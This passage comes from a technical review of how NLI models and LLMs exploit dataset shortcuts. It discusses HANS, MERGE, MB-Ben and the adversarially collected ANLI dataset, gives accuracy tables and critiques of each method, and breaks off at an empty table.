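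With the nouns removed, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without the known cues (37% to 57%). This included Grok 4.7, which had shown little difference between MNLI and ANLI but kept 50% on the MNLI-style pairs and 42% on the others. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested this way showed the reverse, keeping 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the others. No model could have memorised these pairs, so the pattern can arise from the way the hypotheses are written.

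These results are strong evidence that the cues alone can produce the effect, but they do not rule out that some LLMs have memorised MNLI. All the models were tested on the same small set of pairs, most of them labelled by only one volunteer, and the hypotheses without the known cues were also longer. The results also do not show that LLMs need shortcuts, since all eight scored between 93% and 98% on undamaged pairs without the known cues. A model that can make the inference and one that relies on cues may get the same MNLI score.

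Using BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found another way that models can do well without the evidence. On recent yes-or-no questions, a simple classifier that saw only the question scored 64.5%, just below the majority baseline of 64.9%, so the usual test gives no sign that the questions contain clues to the answers. Yet five LLMs kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages, probably because they had learned the biomedical facts in pretraining. Such knowledge usually leads to the correct answer on BioASQ, but it can result in unsupported claims when a system is meant to answer only from a supplied document.

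## Controlled changes to entailment pairs

People rarely write sentences without nouns, so a low score on them may only mean that the input was too damaged to judge. A challenge set keeps both sentences intact. Its designers choose a shortcut that usually works in the training data and write pairs for which it gives the wrong answer. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but does not entail that hypothesis. A model that treats high lexical overlap (the share of words that two sentences have in common) as entailment gets the first premise right and the second wrong, while one that distinguishes who paid whom gets both right.

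The pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer serve as a control. A model that also does badly on these pairs may simply have trouble with the sentences. A model that relies on the shortcut should get nearly all of these pairs right and nearly all of the others wrong.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), the best-known challenge set for NLI. HANS tests for three heuristics, or shortcuts, based on sentence structure.

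| Heuristic | A premise supposedly entails | Pair for which this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

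Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it in the table. All three work well on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. For the constituent heuristic, the counts were 1,004 and 58. A model may learn little about overlap even from the 261 exceptions, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by associating negation with contradiction and still use the overlap heuristic for everything else.

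HANS has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates. Each heuristic gives the correct label for pairs from five templates and the wrong label for pairs from another five. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, to avoid hypotheses such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject just because they are absurd. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI's training set.

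They trained four models on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence; and BERT. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so they counted predictions of "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Random guessing scores 50%. In each HANS column of the table, the first figure is accuracy (%) on pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer, and the second is accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong one.

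| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |

People found HANS harder than MNLI but did not show this pattern. Ninety-five crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% for crowd workers on MNLI in an earlier study. The HANS workers scored 75% on entailments and 77% on non-entailments, so they erred about equally often in both directions. Three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97%. The HANS crowd figures exclude another 105 workers who got at least one easy control question wrong, such as whether a sentence entails itself.

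*UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for discovering shortcuts, later replicated this weakness in BERT. BERT trained in the ordinary way reached 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the overlap pairs that are not entailments. The reported spread around the 9.5% was 9.8 points. If that spread reflects differences between training runs, two copies of BERT with nearly equal MNLI scores can treat overlap quite differently.

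### Large language models on HANS

LLMs do better on HANS, though unevenly. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, took 3,000 pairs for each heuristic and prompted eight models with either no examples or three from MNLI. The table shows some of their results, with the two HANS figures in the same order as before. The MNLI column is for a sample with equal numbers of each label.

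| Model and prompt | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 76.2 | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 49.4 | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 57.7 | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
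| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 57.8 | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, three examples | 35.6 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |

GPT-4 made no errors on the overlap pairs that BERT had got wrong, but it still labelled about a quarter of the subsequence pairs without entailment as entailments. Mistral-7B made the opposite error to BERT, rejecting about half of the true entailments.

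Three examples in the prompt made LLaMA2-Chat-70B show the full pattern of the 2019 models, while its MNLI accuracy stayed the same. Unlike in a fine-tuned classifier, the pattern in an LLM therefore depends on the prompt. When the model also had to reason step by step before answering, its accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs rose from 3.6% to 66.2%.

ChatGLM3-6B's MNLI score suggests that it answers "entailment" to almost every pair. It got 35.6%, and a model that always answers "entailment" gets a third of a balanced MNLI sample right. So although its HANS results fit the heuristics perfectly, they are probably not evidence about whether it relies on word overlap. BERT's 84% on MNLI rules out this explanation for BERT.

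More recent figures are mostly averages over the whole of HANS, which don't show the direction of the errors. An average of 75% could come from a model that accepts too many false entailments or from one that, like Mistral-7B, rejects too many true ones. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.2% for Qwen3-235B, 73.7% for Gemma3-27B and 65.5% for Llama3.1-8B, all without examples or reasoning. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3%, close to chance, for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on their own benchmark but not on HANS.

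### Changed words, added phrases and paraphrases

Other tests edit pairs from an existing dataset. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) replaced single words in SNLI sentences so that the label depended on how two words relate. For example, a guitar is an instrument but not a piano. People checked every new pair. Because these edits change what a model has to infer, a drop in accuracy may reflect gaps in its knowledge of words as well as reliance on a shortcut.

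*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) includes a test that adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which lowers their overlap with the premise but cannot change the label. Other tests in the paper add a negation in the same way or use pairs that depend on quantities. Yuan and colleagues repeated the negation test on LLMs with phrases such as "and green is not red". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3% and Gemini-Pro's from 76.2% to 53.1%. LLaMA2-Chat-13B stayed at about 54%, but its accuracy was much lower than theirs to begin with. With three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 83.0% to 67.3%.

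The size of GPT-4's drop reflects more than its reliance on negation words. Filler phrases without negation, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, also lowered its score by 18 points, although these were added in different places in the pair. Not all the added phrases are tautologies, either. One of the six, "and history never change", is ungrammatical and arguably false, so a model may have been right not to label the longer hypothesis as entailed.

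A contrast set is a group of test items made by slightly editing an original item, usually so that the correct answer changes. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts write the edits by hand and gave a model credit for a set only if it got every item right. This strict scoring matters because a shortcut that gives every item in a set the same answer will usually get some of them right. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020) generated contrast sets for SNLI and MNLI automatically.

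Paraphrase tests do the reverse and keep the meaning while changing the words. Three studies used this design:

- Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) paraphrased premises, hypotheses or both in the first three PASCAL entailment sets and checked whether a model's answer stayed the same.
- Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) paraphrased hypotheses from SNLI, MNLI and ANLI and made the same comparison.
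- Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) worked with two less strict forms of inference, in which one picks the likelier explanation of an event or judges whether new information strengthens a conclusion. They compared the answers to different paraphrases with each other and with the gold label.

A model that changes its answer when the meaning has not changed must be wrong at least once, whatever the gold label is. But consistency alone is a weak standard, since a model that always answers "neutral" is consistent. Paraphrases are also hard to produce automatically. About 44% of those that Verma and colleagues generated were faulty, so people had to check them all. And a paraphrase usually alters both the sentence structure and the overlap between premise and hypothesis, so when the answer changes, it is unclear which alteration caused it.

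### Swapping the words that both sentences share

In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) set out to make an easier test. They kept the overlap, the sentence structure and the underlying inference unchanged, so that any shortcut that worked on the original pair would also work on the new one. If models still failed, the difficulty of the new test would be a poor explanation.

The method replaces a noun, verb or adjective that appears in both sentences. Several BERT-type models, which predict hidden words, each generate 200 possible replacements. Zgreabăn and colleagues keep a replacement only if it is the same part of speech, does not already occur in the pair, fits both sentences and is at least as probable in its context as the original word. For example, replacing "yellow" with "teenage" produces "A teenage dog is running in a field near a mountain" and "A teenage dog is running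 outdoors", and the second sentence still follows from the first.

They applied this to the SNLI test set and MNLI's two development sets and kept the pairs with at least 20 variants: 2,222 from SNLI, 3,663 from MNLI's matched genres and 4,016 from the mismatched ones. One of the three researchers then checked 100 variants from each set and judged that the label still held in all 300. The same researcher rated fluency as good enough in all the matched variants, 98% of the mismatched ones and 91% of the SNLI ones. The variants also kept the annotation artefacts, as intended. A hypothesis-only model scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MNLI ones, well above the 33% expected from guessing.

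Accuracy barely fell when each variant was scored separately, so Zgreabăn and colleagues also scored each original pair by its whole set of variants. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels at least a given proportion of its variants correctly. If a model labels 18 of 20 variants correctly, the pair passes at a threshold of 90% and fails at 95%. They then looked for the threshold at which the share of pairs counted as correct equalled the model's accuracy on the original pairs. For most models it was about 50%, meaning that they matched their original accuracy only when they were allowed to get up to about half of a pair's variants wrong. The highest threshold was 58%, for a large BERT trained on SNLI and tested on the matched MNLI variants.

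A figure near 50% is weaker evidence of poor generalisation than Zgreabăn and colleagues take it to be. With 20 variants per pair, averaging the score over all thresholds from 5% to 100% gives the model's ordinary accuracy on the variants, which was close to its accuracy on the original pairs. Since the score can only fall as the threshold rises, it must cross its average at some threshold, often near the middle of the range.

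Suppose a model gets all 20 variants right for 88 out of 100 pairs, half of them right for four pairs and none right for eight. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Its threshold score is 92% for thresholds up to 50% and 88% for higher ones. If the model also scored 90% on the original pairs, its threshold score crosses that original accuracy just above the 50% threshold, yet is only two points lower when every variant must be right. The crossing point shows where the score drops below the original accuracy, but not how far.

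The decline at strict thresholds is better evidence. On all three test sets, the best and worst models in each training group scored significantly below their original accuracy at every threshold from 60% up, and the gap grew as the threshold rose. Some of the decline may come from flaws in the variants. If 9% of SNLI variants are not fully fluent, a typical set of 20 contains one or two of them, so a threshold of 95% or 100% partly tests whether a model handles awkward sentences correctly.

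A few of the failures also involve disputed labels. The fine-tuned models got every variant wrong for 30 of the roughly 9,900 original pairs, and human annotators had disagreed widely on about two-thirds of these 30. In one pair, the premise is that a man and a woman sign copies of books, and the hypothesis is that two people "sign copies of their latest novel". The gold label is entailment, by three votes to two, but the premise contains no mention of a novel or of who wrote the books.

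The study tested only two LLMs, both small (Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), on 500 original pairs per dataset with six examples in the prompt. They chose a label without reasoning first. Their scores fell especially steeply at high thresholds, but they had also done worse than most fine-tuned models on the original pairs, by up to 20 points. These results provide little evidence about larger models or models that reason before they answer.

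### Several cues in one pair

HANS varies one kind of cue at a time, whereas ordinary text may contain several that point to the same wrong answer. Sun and colleagues built the MB-Ben benchmark to test models on such combinations. Its pairs combine up to five cues that push models towards "entailment": a hypothesis much shorter than its premise, a speculative word such as "might", high lexical overlap, a high score on an automatic similarity measure, and the pronoun "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. The labels are balanced, so "entailment" is correct for only a third of the pairs.

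To check that cues such as word overlap still affect a recent model, researchers gave GPT-5.1 balanced samples of 3,000 MNLI pairs. When more than 80% of the words overlapped, it answered "entailment" 43% of the time, although only a third of the pairs had that label. Noisy labels may explain part of this. Few MNLI pairs with so much overlap are labelled neutral, so a balanced sample has to include an unusually large share of them, and these may be the pairs that annotators mislabelled.

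On MB-Ben, accuracy fell as the number of cues rose from three to five. Sun and colleagues also point out that scores were lower on MB-Ben than on HANS, but the raw scores are not comparable, because guessing gets 50% on HANS and 33% on MB-Ben. The figures in brackets are rescaled so that 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Model, no examples or reasoning | HANS | MB-Ben, three cues | MB-Ben, five cues |
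|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2 (52) | 68.6 (53) | 53.2 (30) |
| Gemma3-27B | 73.7 (47) | 71.8 (58) | 46.7 (20) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.5 (31) | 49.6 (24) | 34.2 (1) |

After rescaling, the three-cue set is no harder than HANS for Qwen3 and is easier for Gemma3. Only the five-cue set is harder than HANS for all three models. Small differences deserve little weight, because Sun and colleagues report Qwen3's score on the three-cue set without reasoning as 68.6% in one place and 59.1% in another.

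The leading commercial models also struggled with five cues. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 70.7% to 87.9% on the three-cue set, but only from 55.8% to 57.1% on the five-cue set. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on five cues, scoring 61.1% without reasoning and 63.4% with it, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.7% and 56.2%.

Reasoning is unlikely to correct one set of simple cues and leave the other almost untouched, so the difference may come from the labels. In one pair, the premise says that Alex, a constable, patrols the entire city every day to document its architecture, and the hypothesis is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features". The gold label is neutral, because Alex could be a woman. But most readers would take "he" to mean Alex, so "entailment" is a reasonable answer under the PASCAL definition, which is based on what a typical reader would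 infer. Every neutral pair in the five-cue set depends on a pronoun in this way.

A model that read every such pronoun that way and made no other errors would score 67%. All four models that Sun and colleagues tested with reasoning scored lower, and they also made many errors on contradictions, so the dispute over pronouns could explain a large share of the errors but not all of them. It could also explain part of the difference between the two versions of MB-Ben, since each pair in the three-cue version has three of the five cues, chosen at random, and some pairs therefore lack the gender cue.

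### From a failed test to a shortcut

McCoy and colleagues described their models' behaviour as consistent with the three heuristics, which is weaker than saying that the models use them. One reason for caution is that some of the templates are oddly worded, which can lower accuracy by itself. Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran". In "The senators paid in the office danced", readers tend to take "paid" for the main verb and then have to start again. When Zgreabăn and colleagues dropped the filters that kept their variants plausible, the models' scores fell.

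Odd wording cannot explain BERT's worst results on HANS. BERT scored 0% on pairs as plain as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It also labelled equally artificial sentences almost perfectly when the correct answer was "entailment".

Merging neutral and contradiction does not explain the failure either. "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, so "The actor helped the judge" is neutral. Yet the premise suggests that he did not, and an MNLI annotator might choose contradiction. With the labels merged, either answer counts as correct. McCoy and colleagues also trained the models with the two labels merged from the start and got similar results. However, merging hides why a model succeeds. A model that had learned to label every passive sentence a contradiction would get the misleading passive pairs right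 without identifying who did what.

BERT's rule is harder to identify. If it only checked whether the premise contains the words of the hypothesis, it would fail every kind of misleading pair equally, but its scores varied. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It recognised about half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true, but never recognised this of the main clause. It also did worse on subsequences than on constituents, although the constituent heuristic is narrower. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence pairs may be harder, or that BERT has a broad heuristic with exceptions for particular words. BERT had the capacity to do better, since the same model scored close to 100% on HANS after training on similar pairs.

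Very low accuracy can also arise without any shortcut. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tests whether models recognise what an unusual phrasing implies. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he stopped it in some unusual way. The gold labels treat these suggestions as entailments and their opposites as contradictions, and no pair is labelled neutral. Of 188 pairs, DeBERTa and BART got none right and RoBERTa got five. DeBERTa labelled every pair neutral, and the other two did so for about 90% or more. The models may have missed the implication, but "neutral" is correct under the strict definition of entailment, because someone who causes a car to stop may have pressed the brake.

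## Test sets written to defeat a model

The designers of a challenge set must decide in advance which weakness to test. HANS can show that a model relies on word overlap, but not that it miscalculates people's ages. Researchers can instead pay people to find a model's mistakes by trial and error. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known NLI dataset of this kind (ANLI).

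### How writers searched for errors

The writers were Mechanical Turk workers. Each received a premise, usually several sentences long, and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit that label. The model then labelled the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model chose the target label, the writer wrote another hypothesis, trying up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If it chose a different label, the writer explained why they thought it had made the mistake.

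When a pair appeared to fool the model, the writer might have mislabelled it, so two other people also labelled it. If they did not both agree with the writer, a third person broke the tie. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed, and paid writers a bonus for each confirmed model error.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, give an example about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis was "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The target label was entailment, and both checkers agreed with it, but the model predicted contradiction. The writer explained that both films have this title and that in 2019 the original was 41 years old and the remake 15.

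Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, adding the pairs from each round to the training data of the next model. One added source, FEVER, consists of claims paired with evidence.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
| Its NLI training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, how-to guides, an earlier PASCAL set |
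| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test pairs | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Hypotheses where model and writer disagreed | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Hypotheses with a confirmed model error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, writers tried to fool several copies of RoBERTa from different training runs, with one picked at random each time, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The rate of confirmed errors rose slightly in round 3 because of the new types of text, but on Wikipedia premises alone it fell to 6.9%.

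The development and test sets contain only model errors that checkers confirmed. Checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the last two rounds, so without checking, many test labels would have been wrong or doubtful. The training sets consist mostly of hypotheses that the model labelled as the writer intended, and nobody checked those.

### What the pairs require

Williams and colleagues analysed ANLI by having a linguist tag all 3,200 development pairs with the kinds of inference a person would need to find the label. This took several hundred hours. A second expert tagged 200 of the pairs, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about the main categories. A pair can have several tags, so the percentages of pairs with each tag add up to more than 100.

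| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge and plausibility | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic inferences, such as negation, comparison and word meaning | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference, including pronouns, names and family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Wordplay, reordered sentences and implied meaning | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |

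Most reference pairs depend on working out that two expressions refer to the same person or thing. Only a small share depend on facts about names, such as Ralph being a man's name. Reference was the hardest category overall for the models in the study.

Pairs involving numbers became less common in later rounds, probably mostly because the sources changed. Their share barely moved between the first two rounds, which both used Wikipedia, then halved in round 3, when other sources came in. Across the dataset, 39.7% of Wikipedia pairs involve numbers, compared with 17.2% of news pairs, 10.5% of how-to pairs and 3.5% of fiction pairs. Williams and colleagues suggest a different cause, that training on round 1 had made the later models better at numbers.

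### Scores since 2019

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model, and measured these accuracies (%). Random guessing would score 33%. The ANLI figures are for the test sets and the MNLI figures for the matched development set.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
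| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

BERT scored zero on the round 1 test set because the set contains only pairs that this BERT model had got wrong. It had agreed with the writers on about 70% of all their round 1 hypotheses, even though they were trying to make it fail. The RoBERTa models attacked in rounds 2 and 3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on those rounds' test sets. They scored above zero because a pair only had to mislead one of several copies of the model, but below chance because the copies shared many weaknesses.

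Prompting an LLM did not help at first. GPT-3 scored little above chance in 2020. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) prompted six base models, pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions: three sizes of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. On the round 3 development set, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. All did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with one, but using more than three or four added little.

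To check whether models had seen the test, Madaan and colleagues also pretrained two models of their own and searched the pretraining data for runs of eight tokens from the test pairs. Nearly every ANLI pair had a match, probably because the premises come from public text, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that this overlap raised the scores. They did not run this check on the six public models.

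Grok 4.7 reached the highest recent score, 77.9%, in the word-removal study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, where it was prompted and reasoned before answering. The study's sample was too small to establish an improvement over the 70% ceiling on round 3 of ANLI. ANLI's answers have also been online for years and may have been in Grok's training data.

Small models still score much lower, even after fine-tuning. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tested a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, it scored at chance on ANLI, so there was no sign that it had memorised the answers. After fine-tuning on SNLI and then ANLI, it scored 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9% on the three rounds, using graphs of the propositions in each text instead of the text itself. These scores are close to RoBERTa's 2019 results on rounds 2 and 3, but 16 points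 lower on round 1. Fine-tuning on ANLI also lowered the model's SNLI accuracy from 89.2% to 78.2%.

### Adversarial pairs as training data

Nie and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from adversarial pairs than from ordinary ones by training RoBERTa on two sets of equal size. One set contained only SNLI and MNLI pairs, and the other had some of those pairs replaced with ANLI pairs. The replacement raised accuracy on the ANLI development sets from 45.1% to 72.6% in round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% in round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% in round 3. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by at most half a percentage point.

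Nie and colleagues also used the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, most of which are altered MNLI pairs. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's other training data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms in the matched genres from 81.6% to 85.9%. Scores on the negation and word-overlap tests changed by less than a point. Nie and colleagues describe ANLI as particularly useful for all four tests, but RoBERTa's results support this only for numbers and antonyms. The large gain on numbers makes sense, since about 40% of the development pairs in ANLI's first two rounds involve them.

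Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this affordable, they used only ten premises, each a paragraph from Project Gutenberg, and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Separate groups of workers wrote hypotheses with no model, against a fixed RoBERTa model, or against a RoBERTa model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed a check by other workers.

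Wallace and colleagues then trained copies of the same initial model on each set. They tested these copies on 979 pairs that NLI researchers had written for the same ten paragraphs without a model, on which people scored 93.2%. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained on pairs written against the retrained model was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The model trained on pairs written against the unchanging model scored between the two.

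The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without the premise. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on the pairs written against the retrained opponent and 75.4% on the ordinary ones. The adversarial data helped ALBERT as well as RoBERTa. ALBERT, a different pretrained model, reached 85.8% with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. Each adversarial pair cost about twice as much, but adding more ordinary data soon stopped improving results much.

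The benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and on MNLI's mismatched genres, all three trained models did about as well as the initial model. This is weak evidence against adversarial training in general, because the initial model had already learned from more than 900,000 ordinary pairs, and 7,000 more about ten paragraphs were unlikely to change its behaviour elsewhere. But it means the 26% reduction in errors is evidence of better coverage of familiar premises rather than better generalisation to new ones.

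### Ranking models by one model's errors

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that a model can do well on an adversarial test by making different errors from the model it was written to defeat, rather than fewer. Suppose that on the same 1,000 ordinary pairs, models A and B each mislabel 100, with 40 errors in common, and model C mislabels 200, including 50 that A got wrong. On a test made up of A's errors, A scores 0%, B 60% and C 50%. C beats A even though it makes twice as many errors on the ordinary pairs.

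Bowman and Dahl also object that a test set written to defeat a model leaves out the parts of the task that the model already handles well. A new model could do badly on those parts without losing any points.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how filtering a test set with one model affects the ranking of models. They used 18 models in turn to filter existing test sets, including SNLI and MNLI. For each filtering model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the pairs that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining pairs. The ranking changed with the choice of filtering model. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when it and the filtering model came from the same pretrained model. Filtering with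 the strongest model left every model at 45% or below on MNLI. Stronger filtering models also kept more pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed.

Phang and colleagues also took models trained on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI, because its pairs were newly written by paid workers rather than filtered from existing data. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored around chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers were trying to fool in those rounds, scored well below chance. Nie and colleagues' results fit this pattern. After training on ANLI, RoBERTa led BERT by five points on MNLI and 16 on round 1, but by less than a point on rounds 2 and 3, where XLNet overtook it. Phang and colleagues caution that two targeted models are too few for firm conclusions about human-written sets. They accept adversarial tests in principle, but advise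 against using the targeted model to measure how hard such tests are.

The case for adversarial tests is that ordinary ones stop being informative once most models do well. Bowman and Dahl acknowledge this problem. By 2021, leading systems had approached or passed human scores on all nine GLUE tasks. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many test pairs. Some of the remaining errors may also be debatable. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got "wrong" and found room for disagreement about the label in every one. ANLI, an adversarial test, still separated larger models from smaller ones and left room for improvement.

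Bowman and Dahl would prefer larger, harder and more carefully labelled ordinary tests, but they also see a place for contests that measure how hard it is to find errors in each of several systems. ANLI's collection records provide a rough version of this measure. The rate of confirmed errors fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2. This is better evidence of a stronger second model than either model's score on its own test set, though the comparison assumes that the writers were equally skilled and the premises equally difficult in both rounds.

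The ranking problem matters less for current LLMs than it did for the models of 2019. Phang and colleagues found the clearest penalty when the tested model was built on the same pretrained model as the attacked one, and Llama and Grok are not versions of RoBERTa. But the gaps in coverage affect every model. ANLI leaves out nearly everything that BERT or RoBERTa could already do, so a score of 70% does not mean that a model gets 30% of ordinary inferences wrong.

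### Reading an ANLI score

Scores on different rounds of ANLI are not interchangeable. The fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 73.8% on round 1 and 44.4% on round 3, so an average over the whole dataset depends heavily on how many examples come from each round. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), a study of how to choose examples for prompts, uses only round 3.

For a model fine-tuned on ANLI, 33% is also too low a baseline. Nie and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa on the same four datasets as the full one, and it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. The full model was 24 points better on round 1, but less than three points better on the other two. The small graph-based model of 2026 appears to be well above chance on rounds 2 and 3, but it beats this baseline by only about two points. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MNLI scored no better than chance on any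 round, so the useful cues come mainly from ANLI's own training pairs. For a prompted model that has not seen those pairs, chance is a more reasonable baseline.

Some labels also depend on when the writers wrote the hypotheses. In 2026 the two *Toolbox Murders* films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses the current year will answer "contradiction" and be marked wrong. Williams and colleagues note the same problem with a hypothesis that a 2012 film is "7 years old this year", but they do not count how many pairs it affects.

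## Entailment models on new datasets and domains

HANS and ANLI contain examples meant to make models fail. Researchers can also test generalisation on datasets that other teams built for their own purposes. In cross-dataset transfer, they train a model on one NLI dataset and test it on others without further training. A model that has learned what entailment is, and not just how it appears in one dataset, should stay accurate on any dataset whose labels mean the same thing.

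### Transfer between SNLI, MNLI and SICK

*Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) is an early systematic comparison of six models, trained on SNLI, MNLI or both and tested on SNLI, MNLI and SICK. SNLI and MNLI differ mainly in genre, while SNLI and SICK share a genre but were collected differently.

The table shows accuracy (%) for four of the models. BiLSTM-max is the type of recurrent network used in InferSent, and KIM adds word relations from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In each cell, the first figure is for the model trained on the dataset named first.

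| Model | SNLI test, trained on SNLI / MNLI | MNLI test, trained on MNLI / SNLI | SICK test, trained on SNLI / MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
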